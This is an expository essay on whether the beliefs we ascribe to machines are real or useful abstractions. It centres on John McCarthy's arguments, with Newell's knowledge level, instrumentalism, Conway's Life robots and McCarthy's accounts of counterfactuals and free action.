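# Are the beliefs we ascribe to machines real or useful abstractions? McCarthy, Shoham and functionalism

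## What it means to say that a machine believes something

To ascribe a mental state to a machine is to describe it as believing, wanting or having promised something. Programmers and ordinary users do this all the time, mostly without noticing. For example, when someone submits a long web form and lands on the login page, a colleague might explain, "The server thinks you've logged out." This is a good explanation because it accounts for what happened and suggests the remedy, which is to log in again. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether it is also true and, if so, what makes it true.

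When a user logs in, a typical web server creates a record of the visit, called a session, and gives the browser a code that identifies the record. The browser returns the code with every later request, and the server looks the record up. If the record has expired, the server sends back the login page. An engineer could explain all this without saying that the server "thinks" the user is logged out. The word might refer loosely to the expired record. It might describe how the server now behaves towards the user, whatever its records look like. It might mean that the record plays roughly the same role in the server as a belief does in a person. Or it might be a figure of speech, like saying that a river wants to reach the sea.

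In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, discussed ascribing beliefs to a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. If the system will not run somebody's program, McCarthy wrote, it may believe that this user has just had a turn or has exhausted his quota. A person can often test such guesses while knowing little about how the system works inside.

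### Attitudes and what they are about

Philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at a content that can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form for reporting such attitudes as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P a sentence that expresses the content. Examples are "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life" and "Yifeng doubts that New York City will exist in four hundred years". The content, or proposition, is what a sentence shares with its translations, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. "The server thinks that you have logged out" also fits this form, with the server as S.

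Belief in this sense requires neither reflection nor strong conviction. People believe that they have heads and that the mug is on the desk, though they hardly ever think about either. So whether the server believes something about its users doesn't depend on whether it reflects on them.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sorts the attitudes into two broad groups, the belief-like and the desire-like, which are usually distinguished by "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to match the world, whereas the world is supposed to come to match a desire. If the server believes that the user has logged out and she has not, its belief is mistaken. If the server wants her to type her password and she goes home instead, its desire is unsatisfied but not mistaken.

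Philosophers also say that beliefs and desires are *intentional*, meaning that they are about something. The word does not mean "on purpose" here, although an intention to do something is one example of a state that is about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the term to the Latin *tendere* and explains the image behind it, in which the mind is a bow whose arrows can point at different targets. The Austrian-German philosopher Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874.

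Being about something differs from physical relations in two ways. First, the object need not exist. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, then Caesar exists, but a person can admire Sherlock Holmes, who does not. In the same way, the server can be said to believe in a logout that never took place. Second, it matters how the object is described. Someone who does not know that Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is. Suppose the expired session belongs to account 5517, whose holder is the head of the physics department. It would be strange to say that the server thinks the head of the physics department has logged out, when its records contain nothing about physics. A physical relation holds however we describe the object, so if the server stands next to the account holder's office, it stands next to the office of the head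 of physics.

Brentano concluded that intentionality is the mark of the mental: all mental states have it, and no physical phenomenon has anything like it. A server is a physical object, so on his view either it is more than a physical phenomenon or its expired record is not really about anyone. To avoid this choice, some later writers have tried to explain in physical terms how a state can come to be about something. Others start from the fact that words and pictures are also about things, at least when people use them to convey what they think. The session record might be about the user only in the way a note on the fridge is about milk, because somebody set it up to be read that way.

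This discussion concerns belief, desire and commitment, where a commitment is the state of someone who is bound to do something, as after a promise. Whether machines feel anything, such as pain or pleasure, is a separate question. Another reference article, also called *Propositional Attitudes*, warns that states with content may not form a class wholly distinct from other mental states, though it adds that most philosophers of mind accept some important distinction here. A rough distinction is enough for present purposes, because we can ask whether the server believes that a user has left without first deciding whether it feels anything about it.

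### Several descriptions of one machine

Part of the difficulty is that there is always more than one correct way to describe a computer. An electrical engineer can describe the server as a pattern of voltages, and a programmer can describe it as a program that compares a stored time with the present time and sends a certain page if the gap is too long. The colleague who said that the server "thinks" something described it in a third way, in terms of what it takes to be true and what it is trying to do, which is presumably to keep strangers out of other people's accounts.

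Allen Newell, another founder of the field, gave the best-known account of such levels in *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980), his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He starts from the levels that computer engineers already use. The lowest is the device level, which consists of electrons and magnetic domains. Above it, in order, are the circuit level, with currents and voltages; the logic level, with bits; and the program level, with symbols and expressions. An engineer can define each level on its own, which is why programmers need not know how logic circuits work, or in terms of the level below. Newell held that neither definition is more fundamental and that the two must agree.

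Newell then proposed a further level above these, the knowledge level. At this level the system is an agent with a body, knowledge, goals and a set of possible actions. Its behaviour follows a single law, which is that if the agent knows one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. The description leaves out how the agent stores its knowledge, which belongs to the program level. Newell spoke of knowledge where others speak of belief, but this is recognisably the level at which the server "thinks" that somebody has logged out.

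Newell denied that a level is just a way of looking at the machine. He reasoned that any object can be treated as a mere mass, so we learn little about an object from the fact that it can be treated this way. The logic level describes a circuit in terms of bits, and most ways of wiring components together do not produce anything that computes with bits. That a circuit has such a description is therefore a fact about the circuit. Newell claimed the same for the knowledge level, though as a scientific hypothesis that might turn out wrong.

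Newell and McCarthy both acknowledged that the top level differs from the ones beneath it. McCarthy observed that people who work at a higher level of an ordinary computer can forget about the lower one, because the values at the higher level completely determine what happens at that level. A programmer can work out what a program will output without thinking about the electronics. Descriptions in terms of beliefs and goals are never so complete, and even where the underlying machinery is fully determinate, they are not enough to predict everything the system will do. Newell called his new level an approximation, and accepted that nothing guarantees how much of a system's behaviour it will cover.

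### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about machine belief often go wrong because people confuse three questions: why people describe machines in mental terms, what makes such a description true when it is true, and whether people could manage without such descriptions.

At the start of his paper, McCarthy distinguished between useful, legitimate and logically required ascriptions of belief. An ascription is *useful* when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. It is *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is perhaps never *logically required*, even for human beings. Legitimacy is the closest of the three to the question of whether the ascription is true, but later critics dispute whether it is close enough.

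Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Navigators have long found their way by treating the stars as if they were fixed to a sphere turning around the earth, though there is no such sphere. Similarly, saying "the server thinks you've logged out" may help people get back to work, but that does not show that the server thinks. English speakers could also replace "cousin" with "child of a parent's sibling" and cousins would still exist, so being able to drop the word "thinks" does not show that the server doesn't think.

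In principle, we can predict a program's behavior without ascribing beliefs to it. McCarthy imagined someone with a complete listing of a program, who simulates it together with its surroundings to find out what it will do, without using the concept of belief. It is much less obvious whether anyone could do this with the time and information that people have.

### The comparison with temperature

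A mental description of a machine leaves out nearly all the physical detail, and people adopt it largely because it is convenient. A description can have both these features and still describe something real, and temperature is the standard example.

The temperature of a simple gas depends on the average energy with which its molecules move. For an ideal gas, this average is (3/2)*kT*, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant of nature. Different sets of energies can have the same average. Four molecules with energies of 1, 2, 3 and 6 units have an average of 3, and so do four molecules with 3 units each. A litre of room air holds more than 10²² molecules, so a vast number of arrangements give the same average. The molecules exchange energy at every collision, while the reading on a thermometer in the room stays the same.

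A quantity can be real even if it summarises countless physical states and owes its place in our language to convenience. Temperature is an example. McCarthy pointed out that a program which could represent liquids only through the positions and velocities of their molecules could not handle what people know about a cup of hot coffee. Someone who picks up the cup learns that it is hot but learns nothing about any particular molecule. The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is a convention, but no convention decides which of two cups is hotter, and hot coffee will burn a tongue whether or not anyone finds the concept of temperature helpful.

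This shows that the same could hold for belief, not that it does. Physicists have a rule for calculating temperature from the energies of molecules, but nobody has a comparably precise rule for working out what a machine believes from its physical state. A convenient summary may also fail to be what philosophers call a natural kind, a grouping that reflects how things are and not merely how people sort them. Philosophers say that temperature is a natural kind and jade is not. "Jade" is a single name for two different minerals, and a chemist who wants general laws is better off studying them separately. *Multiple Realization, Reduction and Mental Properties* argues that the variety of things called jade does not explain why jade fails to be a natural kind, and that comparing the variety underlying jade and temperature cannot settle which is one. If that is right, the variety of machines and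 brains that might "believe" the same thing is not enough to rule out belief as a natural kind.

### Realism, instrumentalism and five answers

Realists about attitudes hold that a correct ascription states a fact about the system, whether or not anyone finds the ascription useful. Instrumentalists hold that ascriptions are tools for prediction and need not state any further fact. For a realist, a server either believes that a user has logged out or does not, even if nobody ever needs to explain the server's behavior.

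Instrumentalism has a hard and a soft form. Hard instrumentalists hold that beliefs do not exist in any sense, though talking about them is useful. This is a version of eliminativism, which holds that beliefs no more exist than phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off. Soft instrumentalists hold that beliefs are real, but less robustly than people suppose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them with the equator. No red stripe runs through the Congo, but it can still be true that a country lies on the equator, and this tells us where the country is.

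Soft instrumentalism is hard to separate from realism, and reference works draw the line in different places. The Stanford entry cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett as an example of soft instrumentalism. The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts realism only with eliminativism. It counts anyone who thinks our appeals to belief are legitimate as a realist, and it discusses Dennett's view among the realist ones. The two entries describe much the same position, but they differ over how much more than a pattern in someone's behavior a belief must be to count as real.

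There are five main answers to the question of what "the server thinks you've logged out" could mean:

- For McCarthy, the ascription is legitimate if it conveys the same information about the server as it would about a person, and if it belongs to a set of ascribed beliefs that is reasonable as a whole.
- For the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who set out a style of programming built on mental terms in *Agent-oriented programming*, a machine is an agent with beliefs and commitments because someone has chosen to analyse and control it in those terms, which he defines precisely.
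- For functionalists, the server believes it if the server is in a state with the causes and effects that are characteristic of that belief, whatever the state is made of.
- For Dennett, the server believes it if attributing that belief, as one would to a rational agent, captures a pattern in its behaviour that more mechanical descriptions miss.
- For those who deny that machines have attitudes, the server believes nothing, and the sentence is at best a figure of speech that borrows its sense from the minds of people.

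The view that machines don't really have beliefs was long common. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, much of the classic literature counted thermostats and chess computers as believers only on theories that define belief as a tendency to behave in certain ways, or else in a "parasitic" sense. Large language models have cast doubt on that view, because they may qualify as believers on other theories if they represent the world in sufficiently complex ways.

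## McCarthy's reasons for describing machines in mental terms

McCarthy came to these questions because he was trying to build intelligent programs. A program that plans trips has to work out what a travel agent and an airline's reservation computer know, so its programmer has to decide when the program is correct to ascribe knowledge to a person or another machine. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* opens with the example of a frustrated traveller who says that a reservation system knows he wants a seat to Boston, and that it can give him one but won't. McCarthy wanted to know when such statements about machines are correct.

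### The comparison with people

McCarthy considers it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so gives us the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Suppose Maria thinks the bakery is shut. We can expect her not to walk there for bread, and to change her mind if a neighbour comes back with a warm loaf. Now suppose a delivery program "thinks" the bakery is shut. If we can expect it to leave the bakery off today's route, and to put the stop back after a message from the baker, then we have learned much the same about the program as about Maria.

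McCarthy did not say how much of the information has to match. He came closest in a popular article, *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), where he discussed the sentence "The dog wants to go out". The sentence is useful because it is connected with the dog's behaviour, its next move and its nervous system, and because it corresponds in an informative way to similar sentences about people. It does not abbreviate a report of the dog's behaviour, since people can tell that a dog wants to go out from many different signs. It also does not predict the dog's next move or describe its nervous system, about which the speaker probably knows nothing. The speaker need not think that the dog knows it is a dog, or even that it knows it wants to go out.

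McCarthy argued that a statement carries information only if things could have been otherwise, so an ascription must also distinguish the machine's present state from its other possible states, or from the states of other machines. "The river wants to reach the sea" makes no such distinction, because people would say it of any river on any day. "The computer wants more paper" is more informative. In his *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (1983), McCarthy considered the complaint that this is just a long-winded way of saying that the printer is out of paper. He replied that the computer might ask for paper early, because it expects a long job or because the competent operator is about to go off duty, or it might be mistaken about how much paper is left. In these cases it is still right to say that the computer wants more paper, even though the printer has not run out.

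An ascription's usefulness is separate from its legitimacy. McCarthy thought mental descriptions are easiest to apply to machines whose structure we know, such as thermostats, and most useful for things whose structure we hardly know. An ascription can be useful in a way without being legitimate. A child who thinks the stove is angry will keep her hands off it, but calling the stove angry does not convey the same information as calling an aunt angry.

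### What this implies about human belief

McCarthy's remark that ascribing beliefs is perhaps never logically required applies to humans as well as machines. The usual reason for saying that a machine's beliefs are only a manner of speaking, while a person's are real, may extend to people too. Many people would say this because the machine's behaviour follows from its circuits and instructions, so talk of belief adds nothing. If a person's behaviour likewise follows from the state of her brain and body and what happens to them, then by the same reasoning her beliefs may also be only an abstraction.

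We also don't find out what people believe by inspecting their brains. McCarthy and Hayes observed in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969) that we never know a person well enough to list his internal states. We ascribe beliefs to other people because doing so helps us understand what they will do and how our actions will affect them, and McCarthy held that we have the same reason to ascribe beliefs to machines.

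Given this symmetry, beliefs could be abstractions in both cases or real in both. In 1979 McCarthy did not choose between these options. He thought that settling the dispute would take more technical knowledge than anyone then had, and he hoped that work on formal theories of belief would replace it, as technical work had largely replaced disputes about the foundations of mathematics. He even allowed that his account was logically compatible with souls, so long as we think of them as additional automata that interact with certain complex physical systems.

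The symmetry is also open to challenge. Maria seems to know some of her own beliefs without studying her behaviour. Perhaps "Maria thinks the bakery is shut" also reports a state that is about the bakery whether or not anyone interprets it that way. If so, "thinks the bakery is shut" conveys more about Maria than about the delivery program, and ascribing the belief to the program fails McCarthy's own test. We therefore cannot use the test to decide whether machines believe things until we know what we mean when we say that people do.

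### Six reasons to ascribe beliefs to a program we have in full

McCarthy gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even when somebody has its complete listing. They are easiest to follow with his own example, a time-sharing system that refuses to run a user's program. Such systems often stay in use for years, and the people who repair them often didn't write them. McCarthy suggested four explanations for the refusal: the system may believe that the user doesn't want to run, that he has just run, that he has used up his quota, or that his program needs an unavailable resource. The user can test these guesses without reading the listing, by submitting the job again, waiting a while, checking his account or asking for less memory.

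McCarthy's reasons, applied to this case, are as follows:

1. The listing does not show what state the program is in now, and usually nobody can observe that state directly. What people do know, such as that the system refuses one user and serves the others, may be easiest to express as a belief about that user.
2. A simulation may run a billion times too slowly. It would also have to include the system's environment, here a crowd of people typing at terminals, and nobody has the initial conditions or the laws for them. Someone who ascribes a belief to the system may be able to predict what it will do without any computer.
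3. Beliefs can support general statements, for example that the system will turn away anyone whose quota it believes to be exhausted. No finite number of simulations could establish this.
4. The beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the details in the listing.
5. The designer probably thought about the program in these terms, which helps with debugging. An engineer can diagnose a false belief first, and then read only enough of the code to find how the program represents that belief and what caused it.
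6. A difference between two programs may be clearest as a difference in belief. Perhaps last month's version of the system believed that a person using two terminals was two people, and this month's version does not.

In an earlier draft of the popular article, McCarthy (1983) conceded that the programmer who wrote the operating system might be able to translate such statements into statements about the computer's memory, but said that a user usually couldn't, even if he was also a system programmer.

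McCarthy described all six reasons as epistemological. They concern the limits on what people can find out, predict and generalise about a program from its elementary structure. An instrumentalist could accept all six and still deny that the program believes anything. But the point about debugging is awkward for the strictest form of instrumentalism. An engineer who suspects a false belief expects to find something wrong in memory, such as an outdated quota, and expects the system to behave differently once she corrects it. If this works repeatedly, the beliefs she ascribes to the system must correspond to something in the machine, though whether that should be called a belief is a further question.

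### Complete descriptions and usable descriptions

McCarthy's six reasons rest on a distinction he had already drawn with the computer scientist Patrick Hayes. A representation is *metaphysically adequate* if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts about the aspect of it that interests us. Their examples were representations of the world as a collection of particles with forces between them, and as one giant quantum-mechanical wave function. A representation is *epistemologically adequate* for a person or machine if they can use it in practice to express the facts they actually have. Nobody can use particles or wave functions to express the fact that John is at home, or that dogs chase cats. People can easily express these facts in ordinary language, but they can't use it to express what they know about how to recognise a particular face.

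The same contrast applies to descriptions of people. One could describe a person as an automaton, with a list of possible states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and incoming signals. McCarthy and Hayes suggested that representing someone's knowledge this way might take 2 to the power of 10¹⁰ states, a number with about three billion digits. Such a description might be metaphysically adequate, but no one could ever tell which of these states Maria is in, while anyone who saw her turn back from the bakery could say that she thinks it is shut.

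McCarthy wrote that one might summarise his 1979 paper as claiming that we need mental concepts for an epistemologically adequate representation of facts about machines, especially future intelligent ones. This is compatible with his remark that mental ascriptions are perhaps never logically required. A complete description could leave them out, but we may need them, or something with the same structure, to say reasonably briefly what we know.

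The distinction shows why a machine could have beliefs even if they don't appear in a full physical description of it. John has a telephone number, although it doesn't appear in the wave function of the universe. However, our need for the concept of belief doesn't prove that machines have beliefs, because people with limited knowledge can also come to depend on a fiction, as navigators did on the sphere of fixed stars.

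### Why the mental level is incomplete

A programmer can ignore the electronics because the values at the level of the program are enough to determine what happens there. According to McCarthy, a description is never complete in this way when we ascribe mental structure to human beings or goals to a society, even if the underlying machinery is fully determinate. He offered this as an observation, without an argument, but an example shows how the gaps arise. Suppose the time-sharing system believes that two users have waited equally long, and its goal is to treat them fairly. Neither the belief nor the goal determines who goes first. The code may settle it by reading the table of users from the top. We could ascribe a further belief to cover this case, that users higher in the table should go first. But if we did this for every such detail, we would be restating the code in mental terms, and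 the description would be no easier to use than the code itself.

This incompleteness does not by itself make beliefs unreal. A room has a temperature and a pressure even though they don't determine where a speck of dust will drift.

### Robots that know all of their physics

If we resort to mental terms because we know too little, perhaps creatures that knew everything about their physics could do without them. McCarthy considered such creatures in Life, an artificial world devised by the mathematician John Conway. The world's physics consists entirely of rules for updating a grid of cells, each in state 0 or 1. All the cells update together, step by step. A cell in state 0 changes to 1 if exactly three of its eight neighbours are in state 1. A cell in state 1 stays that way if two or three of its neighbours are also in state 1. Otherwise, a cell becomes or remains 0. Conway and the programmer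 Bill Gosper showed that some arrangements of cells would work as general-purpose computers and make copies of themselves.

McCarthy imagined several of these arrangements as robots that investigate their world, communicate, and pursue goals together and in competition. Each robot can know the laws of its world exactly. If the world started with a finite number of active cells, each robot can also have a record of its initial state. By contrast, human scientists don't know the fundamental physics of their world, and quantum mechanics seems to prevent them from learning the exact initial state of anything.

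Even so, the robots can't calculate the future in time to use it. A robot can simulate the history of its world from the beginning, but the simulation runs more slowly than the world, so it never catches up with the present. No mathematical shortcut works in general either. If a method could predict any arrangement of cells faster than it develops, someone could build a robot that uses the method to predict its own next action and then does something else. The prediction would be false, so no such method exists. McCarthy compared the full proof to the proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Some arrangements are easy to predict, such as those that never change, but that is little help in predicting other robots.

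McCarthy then claimed that a successful robot would need to ascribe purposes and beliefs to its fellow robots, and to predict that they will act in ways they believe will achieve their goals. He admitted that he had no idea how to prove this mathematically. The argument about self-prediction does not prove it, because it shows only that no method works for every arrangement. A robot needs a method that works reasonably well for its neighbours, and a record of how they usually behave might be enough. McCarthy's claim is more plausible if the neighbours can plan, because a planner in a new situation may do something it has never done before. Knowing what it wants and what it has noticed would then help predict its actions. This is still a judgement about which methods work well, and one could test it by building competing programs.

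The robots' designer could build in their psychology, or they could learn it from experience and teach it to one another. They could also derive it from the laws of Life together with the initial state, or find out by experiment how cells make up a robot. They could not derive it from the laws alone, because those laws allow infinitely many ways of constructing a robot. McCarthy thought our own position is similar. He held that neurons can be combined to compute anything, so basic neurophysiology is compatible with any mental structure. To find out what structure people have, we must do psychological experiments or determine the anatomy of the brain and the information stored in it.

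Even in a world made only of cells and three rules, no one can work out what a particular robot believes from the rules alone. But nothing in the example suggests that the robot's beliefs are anything more than the arrangement of its cells and their surroundings.

### One mental quality at a time

McCarthy tried as far as possible to ascribe mental qualities separately, without first asking whether a machine has a mind. In the earlier 1983 draft, he argued that if we define a mind as something with most of the qualities of the human mind, then present machines have no minds, and ending the discussion there loses us the benefit of our intuitive psychology in understanding them. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* he therefore declined to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities". McCarthy noted, for example, that Mycin, a program that recommended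 treatments for bacterial infections, knew nothing about life, death, doctors or hospitals. That is a good reason not to ascribe beliefs about hospitals to Mycin, but it doesn't settle whether Mycin had beliefs about infections.

This separation has limits. A belief leads to action only when combined with a goal, and McCarthy accepted that the two may have to be defined together. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* he also said that mental concepts form a system which we fit to the phenomena as a whole, much as physicists do with "electron" and "quark". His method is therefore better understood as permission to ascribe beliefs and goals to a machine without also ascribing love, humour or self-consciousness to it than as a way to isolate single qualities.

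McCarthy distinguished four levels of self-consciousness. At the most primitive level, the machine can almost always observe or control a substantial set of facts, such as the positions of its joints. At the second level, the machine's language has a term "I" for a lasting object that resembles other objects in some respects, such as having a location. McCarthy did not insist on a single body, since a computer's sensors and motors might be scattered over many places. At the third level, the machine treats "I" as one actor among others, able to do things under much the same conditions as they can. At the fourth, it can apply "believes", "wants" and "can" to itself, has beliefs about past situations and can imagine future ones.

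A machine could therefore be self-conscious in some respects but not others. McCarthy pointed out that operating systems often compute a checksum of themselves every few minutes to verify that no fault has changed them, and he counted this as a simple form of introspection. Introspection is in one respect easier for programs than for people, because a program can inspect its entire memory.

In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy (1995) turned this classification into the design question of what a robot must know about its own mental processes to carry out the tasks people give it. For example, it must be able to conclude that its memory does not contain the answer to a question and that it therefore has to look elsewhere. McCarthy also commented on qualia, the felt qualities of experience, in this paper, which he kept revising until 2002. He wrote that if the advocates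 of qualia are right, robots apparently won't need them to behave in any way that humans do. The remark leaves open whether a robot that had every level of self-consciousness would feel anything.

### How the view changed

In his popular drafts of 1983, McCarthy emphasized usefulness and dropped the separate test of legitimacy. He wrote in his notes that the real question is which mental qualities it is useful to ascribe to which machines, and under what conditions, rather than whether machines have such qualities. He answered that ascribing a quality is useful when it conveys information we can't express as conveniently in another way.

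He illustrated this with an imaginary climate controller that knows what temperature each member of a family likes. Someone in an overheated room might suspect that the controller has forgotten her preferences, that it has confused her with Grandpa, or that it is trying to cool the room but can't because a valve is stuck. A child who couldn't read the technical appendix to the manual could understand all these explanations.

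The drafts are less clear about whether such descriptions are literally true. McCarthy wrote that we need not ascribe to an automatic teller the thought that there is no money in the account, but that its designers made it act as if it had that thought, and a customer who wants cash should treat it accordingly. This sounds like instrumentalism. But when the instructions for an electric blanket warned that a control on a cold window sill will "think" the entire room is cold, he said that the manufacturer could have left off the quotation marks. He may not have cared much whether such descriptions were literally true or only useful. He remarked that it is hard to be rigorous about whether a machine *really* knows something when nobody can define knowing, and that we understand human mental processes only slightly better than a fish understands swimming.

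An ascription can still fail the test of usefulness. McCarthy recalled that people once explained lightning by what gods or spirits wanted, and tried to placate or exorcise them to protect churches. Lightning rods protected the churches better. He also thought it silly to say "This terminal hates me!" and hit the terminal.

In *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?*, McCarthy (1996) still held that we must understand mind "a feature at a time". He also wrote that we have sufficient reason to ascribe a mental quality if doing so accounts for behaviour to a sufficient degree. In 1979 he had kept the usefulness of an ascription separate from its justification, but here accounting for behaviour is enough to justify an ascription and, almost by definition, makes it useful.

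In the same paper, McCarthy came closest to saying that beliefs exist. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine held that a theory is committed to the existence of whatever its variables range over. A theory that includes the statement "there is something that the travel agent believes and the traveller doubts" is therefore committed to the existence of things believed. McCarthy endorsed Quine's criterion for artificial intelligence, complained that philosophers admitted too few things under it, and said that programs must sometimes quantify over beliefs, hopes and goals. However, the criterion only identifies what a theory assumes to exist, so beliefs are real on these grounds only if the theory is true. McCarthy regarded such theories as approximate, and believed that treating beliefs as approximate concepts removes many of the objections to treating them as things.

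## McCarthy's definitions of belief, tested on a thermostat

McCarthy thought that mental concepts are hard to define partly because people use weak methods of definition. To define "belief", they usually look for a single statement of the conditions under which any system believes anything. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he proposed two other methods. He defined some concepts only within a simplified theory of the system, and for belief he gave criteria for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs at once.

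### Concepts that belong to a simplified theory

McCarthy thought that a mental concept gets its meaning from a whole theory, as "electron" does. But he added that a common-sense concept may have meaning only within its theory, and that nobody can define it more precisely than the theory permits. He called such theories approximate.

To explain the idea, he compared two theories of the same system. *T* is a detailed theory, in which *s* is the system's state. *T'* is a simpler theory with a state *s'* of its own. For a time-sharing system, *T* might be the program listing and *s* the full contents of memory, while *T'* describes the system in terms of users, queues, beliefs and goals. McCarthy connected the two theories as follows:

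- The statement atp(*s*,*T'*) means that the simpler theory applies when the system is in state *s*. It might not apply while the computer is starting up.
- The statement corr(*s*,*s'*) means that *s'* is a simple state corresponding to *s*. Whenever the simpler theory applies, there is such a state: ∀*s* (atp(*s*,*T'*) → ∃*s'* corr(*s*,*s'*)).
- Some quantities appear in both theories, and their values agree. If corr(*s*,*s'*), then *f*(*s*) = *f'*(*s'*). The number of users waiting might be one of these.

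*T'* may also contain quantities that match nothing definite in *T*. One example could be whether the system refused a job deliberately. An engineer might construct a property of the memory contents that matches this quantity, but her choice would often seem arbitrary, because people have only ever used the concept within the simpler theory.

Engineers depend on such theories too. McCarthy's *Approximate Objects and Approximate Theories* gives the example of a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. Designers use a theory that covers one common type only when its two inputs are opposite. If the inputs are the same, the manufacturer doesn't guarantee any particular behaviour, or even that two flip-flops will behave alike. An electronic theory covers these cases, but in that theory every flip-flop is different and changes as it ages. The simpler theory describes a standard component with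 fixed behaviour, and designers use it to build working computers.

### What would have happened otherwise

McCarthy wanted to say that a machine acts deliberately when other intentions would have led it to produce a different output. This condition is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been otherwise, so he needed a way to tell which counterfactuals are true.

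Suppose a theory describes part of the world with three quantities, *x*, *y* and *z*, and a fourth quantity, *u* = *f*(*x*,*y*,*z*), depends on them, with *f*(1,1,1) = 3 and *f*(2,1,1) = 5. At present *x*, *y* and *z* are all 1, so *u* is 3. Within the theory, "if *x* were 2, *u* would be 5" is true, because it means that we change *x* to 2 and leave *y* and *z* alone. We can do this because the states form a Cartesian product, in which each component can vary while the others stay the same.

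Outside the theory, the sentence may be false even if *u* = *f*(*x*,*y*,*z*) is a law of nature. Someone might argue that if *x* were really 2, then *y* would be 3, and *u* might not be 5. The same problem arises with a flower bed 4 metres wide and 3 metres long. If the bed were 5 metres wide and its length stayed the same, its area would be 15 square metres. But if the gardener has 14 metres of fencing and must use all of it, a bed 5 metres wide would be 2 metres long, with an area of 10 square metres. Both answers are correct, given what each holds fixed. In *A Cartesian Product Theory of Counterfactuals*, McCarthy (1983) accepted that the meaning of a counterfactual depends on how we divide a state into components.

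Some counterfactuals have no clear answer. *Counterfactuals and Approximate Theories* (1986), another of McCarthy's drafts, considers a point with coordinates (1,2,3). If *x* were 7, the point's distance from the origin would be √(7² + 2² + 3²) = √62, or a little under 8, so it is false that the distance would be 20. But if the point's distance from (2,2,2) were 5, it could be in many places, and the coordinates give us no way to choose one. McCarthy didn't mind, since he only needed a useful set of counterfactuals to have definite meanings.

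His everyday example is a dispute between two ski instructors whose student has fallen. One says the student wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees. The other says he fell because he didn't put his weight on his downhill ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree that the first instructor was right. McCarthy thought they could agree because they share a theory of skiing, in which a skier is roughly a stick figure with joints and masses, moving down a slope of a certain shape. The theory gives the result of each combination of movements, though it doesn't predict what the student will do with his knees. The instructors can therefore change one movement, keep the rest and work out whether he would still fall.

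In the best-known rival account, by the philosopher David Lewis, we consider the possible world closest to ours in which the student bent his knees, and check whether he falls there. McCarthy objected that nobody could program a robot to find that world. Perhaps the student's knees are stiff from a childhood car accident, which happened because a mosquito annoyed his father at the wheel. Without the accident, he might have worried less, eaten more and fallen anyway because of his weight. McCarthy remarked that ski instructors would not normally consider the mosquito.

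McCarthy argued that even if truth is relative to a theory, we can't make a counterfactual true just by choosing a convenient theory, because experience supports some theories over others. The instructors' theory draws on generations of teaching, and if we have good reasons to prefer it, we can regard its counterfactuals as objectively true or false. We can't do the same for "if wishes were horses, beggars would ride", because it has no such theory behind it.

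The computer scientist Judea Pearl raised the question of what to hold fixed when he reviewed *Useful Counterfactuals*, a later version of this account by Tom Costello and McCarthy. His example was a firing squad that shoots a prisoner on a captain's order. If one rifleman had not fired, the prisoner would still be dead. To reach this answer, we infer from the death that the captain gave the order, change only the mechanism that made this rifleman obey, and leave everyone else as they were. If we instead assumed that every rifleman always obeys, we would conclude from this rifleman not firing that the captain gave no order and the prisoner is alive. Pearl proposed that the things to hold fixed are always mechanisms. Costello and McCarthy agreed that their main theorem did not address where the division into components comes from.

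This is a real gap, because a theory can fit everything we have observed and still leave us unsure how to divide it up. McCarthy's note *Concepts Meaningful in Approximate Theories* (1980) also records Patrick Hayes's suggestion that a set of states may have independent components only locally, so that no single division works everywhere. For example, a skier can bend his knees slightly without shifting his weight, but perhaps he can't crouch without shifting it. More recently, McDonald argues in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* that a causal model is accurate only relative to a space of possibilities, so the difficulty is not peculiar to McCarthy's version.

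### Deliberate and free actions

McCarthy used the same method to define free action. He assumed a theory that ascribes beliefs to beings and in which they do what they believe will advance their goals. In such a theory, the belief "I should do X now" causes the being to do X. The action is free if the being would not have done X had it believed "I shouldn't do X now" instead.

Suppose the time-sharing system turns down a user's job because it has concluded that it should. The refusal was free if the system would have run the job had it concluded the opposite. It was not free if the disk holding the job had failed, because then the system couldn't have run the job whatever it concluded. A refusal can be free even if the code and the contents of memory fully determine what the system concludes. We only need a theory in which one belief can change while the rest stay the same, not an account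 of how the world would have had to differ for the system to reach another conclusion.

McCarthy hoped that whether a particular action was free could be a technical question once we had chosen a way to divide the system into components, though people could still argue about whether to accept that division. He also distinguished freedom from praise and blame, which he thought would require further axioms, including at least one moral axiom that does not merely state a physical fact.

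McCarthy later set a stricter requirement. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002), he held that a system has a simple kind of free will only if it works out the consequences of alternative actions and then takes the one whose result it prefers. In his example, greedy John can choose an action that leaves him with two million dollars or one that leaves him with one million. Since he prefers wealth, he will certainly choose the two million, but he decides using a theory in which both actions are open to him. Chess programs choose moves in this way, so McCarthy counted them as having this simple free will. A thermostat reacts directly to the temperature without comparing alternatives, so it has none.

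The philosopher Christian List (2011) defends a related view, arguing that even if the complete physical state of the world allows only one future, a coarser description of an agent and its surroundings can be consistent with several. On both accounts, the alternatives appear when we leave out physical detail.

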